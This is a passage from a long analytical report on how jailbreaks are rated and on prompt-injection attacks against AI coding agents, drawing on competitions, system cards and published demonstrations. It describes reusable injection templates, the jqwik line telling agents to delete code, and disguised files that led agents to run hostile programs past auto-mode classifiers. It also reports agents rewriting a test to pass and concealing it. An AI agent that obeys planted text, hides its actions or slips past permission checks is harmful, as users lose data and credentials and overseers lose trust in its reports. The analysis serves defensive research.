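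| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two ease scores measure likelihood. Graders add the scores to get an overall rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how high or low that rating can go.

The upper limit exists because a jailbreak does no extra harm if attackers could already do the same without it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of getting a model to flood a website with traffic, a service that criminals can already buy. Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would also score zero for gain if Anthropic was right that it added nothing to what other models offered. The lower limit presumably stops a very dangerous jailbreak from getting a mild rating just because it is narrow or hard to use.

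Anthropic's July draft has four similar scores and likewise stops scoring when the capability gain is zero. It calls breadth "universality". It also lowers the gain for unreliable output, because an attacker who needs expert knowledge to pick out the right answers gets less from the model. FAR.AI's graders had no way to lower a score for that reason.

Graders measure gain against the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak's rating can fall even if the jailbreak doesn't change. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw that month would have been severe if no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero for gain today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

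Because this baseline moves, a jailbreak may get a lower score for gain when a rival model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since attackers could easily use the rival instead. FAR.AI considers the same situation from the attacker's side and concludes that criminals will try different models until they find one that helps them. Fixing the jailbreak would achieve less while that alternative existed, but the low score could also give the company with the better safeguards less reason to fix it.

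### Rating a narrow jailbreak and a universal one

Two hypothetical jailbreaks show how the framework treats breadth. Jailbreak N gets a leading model to find flaws in one widely used email server, flaws no other available model can find. It works on nothing else, an expert has to steer it throughout, and finding it took weeks of expensive automated search.

Jailbreak W gets the same model to help with most cyber requests, from writing malware to finding flaws, without having to be adapted to each one. It leaves the model somewhat less capable than it would be without safeguards. A person with modest skills can use W, though finding it required a specialist. Two years later, anyone can look W up, and free tools can do everything it once made possible.

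| | N | W at first | W two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of scores | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal by FAR.AI's test? | No | Yes | Yes |

Universality affects the rating mainly through scope, which initially accounts for three of W's eight points. It can also affect other scores. A jailbreak that needs no redesign is easier to automate, and so easier to deploy. In a long hacking operation, a jailbreak that works for only some of the steps can leave the model much less capable than it would be without safeguards, which lowers the gain.

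The sums alone would be misleading. W still scores eight after it stops being useful to attackers, because it became easier to find as its capability gain disappeared. The cap corrects this by holding W to a low rating. N's sum is only three, although a hidden flaw in software that thousands of organisations run could do enormous damage. The lower limit should keep N's rating from being as low as its sum would imply. FAR.AI's test would ignore N and count W both times.

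The Forum's top score for scope is also much easier to reach than FAR.AI's threshold. FAR.AI divides its technical cyber requests equally among six categories, including malware, network intrusion and data theft. An attack that worked perfectly in two of those categories and nowhere else would succeed on a third of the requests, so FAR.AI wouldn't call it universal. If the two categories were unrelated, the Forum would give it a 3.

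### Attacks delivered by injected text

Neither scheme measures prompt injection. FAR.AI tested models in direct conversations where the attacker was the user. The models had no repository to read and no commands to run, and success meant a harmful written answer rather than an action. FAR.AI's catalogue of techniques allows for text that imitates a tool's output, but the attacker also writes the rest of the conversation. The results therefore concern the refusal barrier and don't show whether a model would mistake a stranger's text for an instruction from its user. Timm and colleagues advise developers to include prompt injection and tool use in their own tests.

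The Forum's framework fits prompt injection poorly for a different reason. Suppose a hidden line in a bug report gets a coding agent to send a developer's login keys to a stranger. Copying a file takes no special ability, so the capability gain is zero and the rating stays low, even if the same line would work on thousands of machines. The harm comes from what the agent can access, which none of the four scores measures. Kumari's *Explained* reports that Microsoft, a Forum member, recommends judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the jailbreak technique alone.

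The Forum does stress that a jailbreak with a score of zero may still be harmful, and it refers such cases to ordinary security practices, including the standard ratings for software flaws. The framework could also cover part of an injection attack if the payload were something the model would normally refuse, such as writing ransomware. Graders could then rate the jailbreak that got past the refusal, but they would have no score for how reliably the planted text hijacked the agent.

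Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, measures injection separately. Indirect prompt injection is one of 17 benchmarks in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) announced on 1 December. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. If the attempts were independent, those rates would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attempt.

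Google's Gemini 4 Argon is the most resistant model in Gray Swan's injection test, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro is one of the two weakest in FAR.AI's jailbreak test. Argon is the newer model, so the contrast may reflect several months of improvements as well as the difference between the two kinds of attack.

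## The competition that found reusable prompt-injection templates

Gray Swan bases its benchmarks partly on public competitions in which people try to break AI models. One of these, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, provides the best evidence so far that attackers can reuse the same injected text for many purposes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Some successful attacks were nearly identical except for the payload, which makes them injection templates. Dziemian and colleagues call these templates universal, which is a weaker claim here than it is for a jailbreak.

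### How the competition worked

The competition ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan designed its 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Fifteen scenarios involved coding agents, 18 involved agents that use tools such as email and shopping services, and eight involved agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. (Four of the 41 served as a pilot, and the main success rates leave them out.)

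Each scenario began mid-conversation, after a user had asked for something harmless and the agent had started work. The participant wrote one piece of the outside text that the agent was about to read. In the coding scenarios, this text could be a code comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change, sometimes in a copy of a real open-source project. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could use its tools several times.

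In one example, a user asks a coding agent to contribute to an open-source database package. Injected text in the project's documentation gets the agent to rewrite a test so that it always passes. The agent then tells the user that the change makes the test more stable.

In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and then hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the agent's reply. Seven scenarios checked only the action, and two checked only the reply. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read an agent's final message and skip the long log of what it did. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes the Arena as the largest injection competition to set both harmful action and concealment as goals.

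Participants had several advantages over a real attacker. They could read the whole conversation, they knew which action to aim for, and they saw the agent's response immediately. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any extra filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. But this seems to understate their vulnerability, because the rates average over every attempt, including clumsy ones, and leave out most of the harmful actions that an agent disclosed. A skilled attacker who didn't mind being noticed might do considerably better.

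### How often the attacks worked

Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. They could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about a quarter of their attempts. Of the submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded.

Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts, followed by models such as Kimi K2 Thinking, at 4.8%. They succeeded least often against Anthropic's models, at 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 main scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

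These figures understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16% of attempts and also met the concealment criteria in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 met the criteria in only 24% of the cases where it took the action, which implies that it did so in roughly 2% of attempts, or four times its headline rate. For a payload such as stealing access keys, the rate of harmful actions is more relevant, because the attacker gets the keys whether or not the agent mentions them.

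Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on the paper, which is a reason for some caution about its models' good results. But Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, so uneven effort is less likely to explain the ranking.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between how often attacks on a model succeeded and its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Even if the correlation is real, it would explain only about 10% of the variation in attack success, similar to the share Davies reported for resistance to jailbreaks.

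Attacks succeeded least often against coding agents, at 2.51%, compared with 3.13% against agents that operate a computer and 4.82% against those that use other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this is because they built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training more closely. That is plausible, but the three groups of scenarios also had different payloads. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of activity, so the comparison could also reflect what a few skilled people chose to work on.

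### Attacks on strong models also work on weak ones

After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. They had selected at most nine attacks for each combination of model and scenario. The table shows how well the attacks transferred, grouped by the model they originally broke.

| Model the attacks first broke | Number of attacks | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
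|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% | (source model) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% | over 10% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | over 10% on each, apart from Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models | 0% |

The pattern matches the suffix experiments, in which strings made on small Qwen models almost never worked on leading closed models. An attacker who wants to hijack many different agents therefore has good reason to practise on the strongest model available. Dziemian and colleagues think an attack that gets past strong safety training exploits a deeper weakness in how models follow instructions, one that most models share.

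Differences between scenarios may explain part of the pattern. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only a minority of scenarios, which were probably easier to attack in general, while some of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL come from scenarios in which nobody broke Opus 4.5. A fairer test would compare attacks from different source models within the same scenarios. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would make attacks seem to transfer more naturally than they did. The sample of 44 attacks is also small, so the lower end of the 44–81% range could be off by around 15 percentage points.

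Across all 2,679 attacks, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL. The 2.5% is slightly inflated because it includes replays of the 44 attacks that had already broken Opus 4.5 once.

The old attacks didn't work equally well on newer models. Only 16% of them worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which hadn't been in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How the researchers found the templates

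To look for templates, Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to turn each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They then compared attacks by cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the lists for two attacks. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers linked any two attacks that scored above 0.8 and treated each group of linked attacks as a cluster. They kept only the five clusters that covered at least three scenarios.

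| Cluster | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 21 | 9 | 0.920 |
| B | 11 | 8 | 5 | 0.829 |
| C | 18 | 7 | 6 | 0.833 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.991 |
| E | 19 | 3 | 9 | 0.845 |

The attacks in cluster A all use the pretence that the agent is inside a simulation. They differ from one another by only a sentence or a few words.

Two attacks can be in the same cluster without resembling each other much if a third attack is similar to both. This probably happened in clusters B and C, whose average similarity is barely above the 0.8 needed for a single link. Cluster A's average of 0.920 is much better evidence of a real template.

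Clusters A, B, C and D, the four largest by number of scenarios, each had a single author, while nine people contributed to cluster E. Each of those four therefore shows one person reusing their own text, as a real attacker would probably do with a template. Reuse also seems to have helped during the competition, because successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time that participants discovered templates that worked widely.

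By this measure, most successful attacks didn't follow a template. The five clusters contain 117 attacks, or about 4% of the 2,679 selected for replay. With a different threshold, the researchers might have found more.

### How universal the templates were

Cluster A worked in 21 of 41 scenarios. If Q is the full set of scenarios, U(a) = 0.51, just enough to count as "most". But this figure pools results from nine models. Each of the 63 successful attacks covers one scenario on one model, so the recorded successes cover an average of at most seven scenarios per model, or 17% of the 41. FAR.AI, by comparison, required a jailbreak to work on 75% of requests on a single model.

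Cluster A might work on more pairs than the table shows, because its author may never have tried it on many of the others. It could also be unreliable on the pairs where it did work. The researchers looked for clusters only after the competition and only among successful attacks, so the table doesn't show how often the same text failed. The paper reports that the wider strategy to which cluster A belongs succeeded in 3.7% of about 9,300 attempts by all participants, only slightly above the competition average of 3.2%. Cluster A may be an unusually good version of that strategy, or its author may have been persistent.

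Many attacks also failed when the researchers replayed them on the Claude and GPT models that the attacks had originally broken, though at least half worked again. The researchers replayed each attack only once per model, so its reliability is unknown.

Someone could test this directly by fitting cluster A's template to each of the 41 scenarios and running each version ten times on each of the 13 models. That would take at most 5,330 runs, compared with the 272,000 attempts in the competition.

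Filling in the payload is harder outside the competition. Participants filled it in after reading the conversation, and they knew the exact command or tool call that would count as success. Someone who plants text in a public code repository has to write it without knowing the user's task or the agent's tools. The template might still work under those conditions, as the optimised triggers in *Neural Exec* did on small models, but the competition didn't test this.

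The competition also can't show whether the templates would get past a refusal. The organisers chose harmful actions related to the agent's existing work, such as marking an important email as read or adding a backdoor to code during a bug fix. A failed attack may have stopped at either the hijack barrier or the refusal barrier, and the results don't show which.

*INFUSE* (2026), a later benchmark, suggests that explicit refusals account for few of the failed attacks. The agent was compromised in 19.6% of injected runs according to a language-model judge and 15.4% according to automatic checks, but no model refused in more than 1.0% of runs.

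CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, puts "universal" in quotation marks in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. It describes families of attacks that were "often able to transfer" across scenarios and models, which is a fair summary of the evidence. The templates are broad in the three ways that matter for an injection (payloads, models and places of entry), but nobody has shown that any of them is reliable in even one of those ways.

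### Whether reasoning protects an agent

Gray Swan switched off the reasoning mode of ten of the 13 models to make the comparison fair to models that have no such mode. Most people who give an agent long coding tasks would leave reasoning on.

Reasoning could help an agent notice that an instruction came from a file rather than from its user. In the replays, 30% of attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without it. In later tests by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the success rate of attacks from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding tasks but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in a web browser. The Arena's results would probably have been different with reasoning on, but it's hard to say which models would have benefited.

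### Later rounds and newer models

Comparing one competition with the next is a poor way to measure progress. In an earlier contest, held in March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The Arena's rate a year later was similar, at 3.2%, but the models, scenarios and attackers had all changed, so the similar rates don't mean there was no improvement. Running the same attacks on successive models is more informative.

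Anthropic did so in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It used 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition, with 28 new scenarios. The organisers had chosen attacks that worked on many models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
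| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Opus 5 was clearly harder to hijack than Opus 4.8, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol hardly improved on GPT-5.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards. It tested the others through public services that may have had some, so the setup if anything favours its competitors. The organisers also share successful attacks with the companies whose models the attacks worked on, which is a more serious concern. Those companies can then train against the kinds of attack the Arena produces, and their scores may improve more than their resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

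Trying again helps an attacker less than one might expect. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The gap was wider in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of Claude Opus 4.5, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. One very strong attack worked 4.7% of the time, which would make success nearly certain within 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%. Vulnerability seems to be concentrated in certain scenarios, so an attacker who keeps failing may gain more from switching to a different task than from retrying the same one.

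### Progress on coding agents

The same system card reports a test of coding agents. Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The probes in the table scan tool output for injections.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken (of 40) | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
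|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 17.44% | 38 | 4.11% | 26 |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 7.03% | 23 | 2.09% | 15 |
| Opus 5, reasoning off | 0.41% | 8 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Opus 5, reasoning on | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 0.31% | 7 | 0.09% | 5 |
| Mythos 5, reasoning on | 0.45% | 8 | 0.41% | 11 |

With reasoning on, the success rate fell by more than 90% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. But Shade had trained on an earlier set of models before Anthropic ran it on the new ones. The Arena showed that attacks developed on weaker models can transfer poorly to stronger ones, so this test probably understates what an attacker who practised on Opus 5 could do. Shade still broke Opus 5 at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 directly.

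A low attack success rate in coding doesn't guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In 129 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 0.45% in the coding test. The attackers and scenarios were different, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large matters for a coding agent that also browses the web. VentureBeat notes that other companies don't break down their injection results by setting, so it's hard to tell whether their models have similar gaps.

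With auto mode's safeguards on, none of the attacks in Anthropic's browser scenarios succeeded against Mythos 5 or Opus 5. Each configuration faced 1,290 attempts, ten per scenario. If the attempts were independent, this result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.23%. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also notes that OpenAI conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

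### When the attacker improves too

OpenAI has automated much of its search for injections by training a model called GPT-Red to attack other models. It then uses the attacks to train its products. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI built a copy of the Arena and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios it hadn't trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, while human participants had succeeded in only a small share. The Arena's low success rates therefore partly reflect the limits of the human attackers, as well as the strength of the models.

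GPT-Red also shows how much an attack's success depends on how well it is executed. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the Arena's attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful strategy, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time. An early version of GPT-Red used the same idea and succeeded against GPT-5.1 in more than 95% of attempts. By July 2026, the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%.

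OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. When Anthropic tested Sol with attacks from the Arena, the rate was 3.1% for a single attempt, about 60 times as high. The two tests used different kinds of attack, but OpenAI had also trained Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and a model should do best against the attacker it trained with. Anthropic's figure is probably a better guide to how well Sol would resist a template from an unfamiliar attacker.

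Open models vary even more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a test in which every model received the same fixed template with different payloads. Across two sets of everyday agent tasks, the template worked 43% to 45% of the time on Inkling 1T, 33% to 39% on GPT-OSS-120B, and almost never on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3. A short instruction telling the agent to treat tool outputs as data cut the rate on Inkling to between 1% and 5%. Reflection warns that these results cover one fixed attack and don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

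Kimi's results show why the warning matters. The fixed template succeeded against Kimi K3 in at most 0.2% of runs. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that in Gray Swan's December tracker, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 64.7% of the time against a later version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The newer model may be weaker, but the gap more likely comes from the difference between the attacks. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, has warned that attackers now write long passages resembling code, which models mistake for real instructions.

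## Attacks on coding agents that are built for one task

An attacker who wants only one thing from a coding agent can study one target, choose one harmful action, and write text that suits both, without needing a reusable template. Two cases from mid-2026 show how much the outcome depends on that text. In one, Claude reportedly noticed an undisguised instruction to delete code and ignored it. In the other, Claude Code and Codex ran a malicious program because running it appeared to be part of their task.

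### The open instruction in jqwik

jqwik is a free library for testing Java programs. On 25 May 2026, its maintainer, Johannes Link, released a version that printed an extra line during every test run, instructing the reader to delete all jqwik tests and code. According to *protestware for coding agents* (2026), the library then sent control characters that wiped the line from a developer's screen. A coding agent usually reads the raw output, where the line remains.

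Link considers generative AI unethical and called the line "openly communicated resistance". The line was visible in the source code, and his release notes strongly discouraged using the library with coding agents. Security scanners were unlikely to catch it because they look for things like unexpected network connections, and the line was a plain English sentence from the project's real maintainer. A user found it two days later.

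*A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents* (Jacobs) reports that the user, Ramon Batllet, said Claude had identified the instruction and ignored it. Batllet worried that a "less-robust agent" might have destroyed someone's work. *When the Maintainer Is the Attacker* (Crosley, 2026) traces the claim to a single session of Claude Code with Opus 4.7. The agent warned its user about the line, deleted nothing, and located the code that had printed it. The attack failed at the hijack barrier because the agent did not treat the line as part of its task.

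One session is weak evidence of how often Claude would do this, and as Crosley notes, it doesn't prove that other agents would have obeyed. Link soon released another version with a milder message that told agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results. By default, people could see this message too.

### The disguised program

On 8 July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov published a demonstration in which coding agents ran an attacker's program on the user's machine. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society. The user had asked for a security test of an open-source library, and Khlaaf and Milanov had added hostile files to their copy of it. They expected safeguards to flag an explicit instruction to run the program, so they made running it look like a routine step in checking the project.

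| Agent | Models | Permission setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 | Auto mode | Ran the hostile program without asking the user |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review | Ran the hostile program without asking the user |

Auto-review, like auto mode, uses a classifier to decide which commands can run without the user's approval. The researchers used standard installations with no plug-ins or special configuration. They built the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. They say they repeated it "numerous times, with success" but give no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how reliable the attack is.

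In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files weren't part of the official library, and Opus 4.8 recognised that the program didn't match the source code supplied with it. Both ran the program anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained any prompt injections, neither found them.

Khlaaf and Milanov contrast their attack with jqwik's instruction, which they say Claude Code stopped but other, unnamed agents did not. A weaker model probably doesn't explain why Claude Code missed their attack, since it was running Opus 4.8, which is newer than the Opus 4.7 that reportedly caught jqwik's instruction. But the two cases also differed in the user's task and the harmful action, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of disguise.

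The researchers conclude that an agent that can run arbitrary code should not examine untrusted material. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees that better training won't remove the weakness, but denies that the weakness rules out using AI for defence. He blames a setup in which one agent handles untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems, with only a classifier to guard it. The demonstration doesn't show which view is right, because it ended as soon as the program ran. Khlaaf and Milanov argue that a similar attack could escape from an isolated environment, but they didn't test this.

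### Why the agent doesn't refuse

Refusal training helps only if the model recognises an action as harmful. A disguise keeps the model from recognising the harm, so the action never meets the refusal barrier. The chance that an injection works is:

P(success) = P(hijack) × P(no refusal, given a hijack)

Suppose an agent accepts injected text as part of its job in 20% of attempts, and in those cases refuses an openly destructive action 95% of the time. The attack then succeeds in 1% of attempts. If the attacker makes the same action look routine and the agent never refuses it, the attack succeeds in 20% of attempts, even though the agent's safety training has not changed.

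Disguising the injected instructions well probably also makes the agent more likely to follow them. Projects routinely include instructions for installing, building and testing the software, and an agent that ignored all of them would be of little use. The agent has to decide which instructions in a file are a normal part of the work, and the attacker writes instructions that look as if they are.

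*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), by Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi, describes an attack that "does not tell the model what to do" but arranges its surroundings so that a harmful route looks like the best way to finish the user's task. This is why Willison calls it a "confused environment attack". The AI Now attack falls between this and jqwik, because its text recommended a harmful step but read like ordinary documentation.

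Asking a person to approve each command may not help much. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one of the permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose in a test environment than a developer would on a real project. But the dangerous commands were not disguised, and disguised ones would presumably be harder to catch.

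### When a light disguise was enough

In 2025, attackers could succeed with much cruder text. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two code editors with built-in agents, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using the models available that spring. The researchers set both editors to run commands without approval and planted instructions in rule files, which developers often download to give an agent coding conventions. A script then asked the agent to reorganise a project's code according to those rules.

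Researchers prepared 314 payloads covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers use. The success rate ranged from 41% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 84% for Cursor with automatic model selection. An attack counted as a success if the agent ran a command that matched the payload's purpose, even if the agent didn't complete the attack. The researchers checked a sample of the successful attacks by hand and found that about 90% had been completed.

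This attack seems less reusable than the Arena's templates. All the payloads shared one template, but the researchers also rewrote any payload descriptions that used openly hostile words, such as "steal", so part of the disguise was specific to the payload. The template also mattered. In a smaller test on Cursor, 15 of 20 payloads worked with the full template, but only one or none worked when the researchers removed most of its framing.

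Payloads that looked like normal development work also tended to succeed more often. On Cursor, those that only gathered information about the machine succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 56% for those that sent data elsewhere. We would expect this if agents judge an action by how ordinary it looks, but the evidence isn't strong because only nine payloads sent data out. Liu and colleagues also couldn't see the agents' reasoning, so when an attack failed, the agent may have refused the instruction or overlooked it.

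Attacks succeed less often against the best current models. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June system card, reports that adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5. In the Arena, people succeeded in about 2.5% of attempts on coding agents. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but they suggest that an attacker now has to put far more work into disguising an injection.

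### How 0% and 60–80% can both be accurate

Claude Code's auto mode blocked every attack in a test of 72 scenarios that Anthropic had commissioned, but Rehberger reported a success rate of 60–80% against it in a small sample. Both figures can be accurate because they answer different questions. For an attack *a* that works with probability p(a), they are:

Fixed test: the average of p(a) over a set of attacks chosen in advance

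Targeted attacker: p(a) for the one attack that the attacker found to work

Trajectory Labs ran the commissioned test and tried each scenario ten times. Anthropic says the test's attacks had been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to the behaviour of the newer models. Rehberger aimed his attack at Opus 5 in auto mode to see whether the zero success rate would hold against a targeted attempt. An attacker in his position can discard a design that fails and try another, and the failures don't count towards the success rate of the design that finally works.

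Suppose one in 200 possible disguises works reliably against an agent and the rest never work. A test of 72 random disguises would miss every working one about 70% of the time (0.995⁷² ≈ 0.70), and in those cases the testers would correctly report a success rate of zero. An attacker who kept inventing disguises would find a working one after 200 tries on average, and could then use it on everyone who ran that agent.

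Neither sample is large enough to give a precise rate. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger's main attack worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant worked in three of five and four of five. These ten successes in 15 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 38% to 88%. If all 720 attempts in the commissioned test had been independent, the true rate for attacks of that kind would almost certainly be below 0.5%. But the test tried each of its 72 scenarios ten times, and tries at the same scenario are likely to turn out alike. If each scenario counts only once, as many as 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable without the test finding any.

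The commissioned attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's auto-review mode and 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access, so they weren't weak against every agent. (OpenAI released a new version of auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so they may be out of date.) The zero success rate against Claude Code is therefore good evidence that it resists attacks made for an earlier Claude model, but much weaker evidence that it resists attacks made for the model it is running.

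Anthropic doesn't seem to dispute that Rehberger's attack worked. Crosley says the company closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" because auto mode is a best-effort convenience and can't be expected to catch a determined attack whose steps each look harmless. Anthropic's announcement also says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. Rehberger thinks this conflicts with advertising a rate of 0.00%. He has a point, since a developer who sees that number could easily take it as a promise about untested attacks.

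### What a tailored attack costs

The attacker first has to learn how the target behaves. Khlaaf and Milanov knew that Claude Code often inspects an unfamiliar program before running it, so they prepared files that would pass the inspection. Rehberger had to know how Opus 5 would respond when its usual approach failed. An attacker can learn this by installing the same agent and experimenting. The AI Now Institute points out that attackers can also learn from a model's replies which parts of an attack look suspicious and need changing. But this knowledge can go out of date when the company releases a new model or changes the permission check.

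The disguise also has to fit what the user is doing. A supposed security check makes sense during a security review, but it would look odd if the user had asked the agent to translate a menu. An attacker who plants files in a public library can't choose the user's request, so a disguise that fits only one kind of task will fail against many of the people who download the library. This constraint was weaker in 2025. When Liu and colleagues varied the user's request, between 15 and 19 of 20 payloads still worked, even if the request was unrelated to the planted rules. Nobody has run the same comparison on the 2026 attacks.

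An attacker usually needs a new cover story for each payload. A story that explains why an agent should run a security check doesn't explain why it should email a customer database to a stranger or weaken the login page. Each new story also has to convince the agent. These attacks are therefore single-task bypasses, even when they work on several models, as the AI Now attack does.

Running a program is a single task, however, that is unusually valuable to an attacker. Once the attacker's program is running, it no longer needs the agent's cooperation and can do whatever the user's account allows. The attacker can also swap in a different program and keep the same story, as long as the new program passes the agent's inspection. Khlaaf and Milanov say that most of their added files could go into any repository. Their attack is very narrow as measured by U(a), because it gets the agent to do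 only one thing, but on a machine with no further protection that may be enough to steal every password and key the user has stored there. The attacker can't use the agent's skill, though, because the program can only do what its author wrote in advance.

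## What a universal jailbreak would change for a hijacked coding agent

An attacker who could switch off a hijacked agent's refusals would no longer have to make every harmful action look routine, and could have the agent apply its own skills to the attack. How much this would help the attacker depends on how often refusals stop hijacked agents now, and on whether a jailbreak that works for a user still works when the agent reads it in a file.

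*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as the first two of seven stages in an attack on an AI application, modelled on the stages of a conventional cyberattack. Prompt injection gives the attacker initial access. The paper compares jailbreaking, the second stage, to privilege escalation, in which an intruder with a limited account gains wider powers. With a language model, those powers are abilities that the model has learned not to use. The remaining stages are reconnaissance, persistence, remote control, spread to other systems, and the harmful action itself.

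### Two chances multiplied

As with the disguised attacks, an injection's chance of success is the chance of a hijack, h, multiplied by the chance that a hijacked agent carries out the payload. The second chance, cᵢ, differs from one payload i to the next:

h × cᵢ

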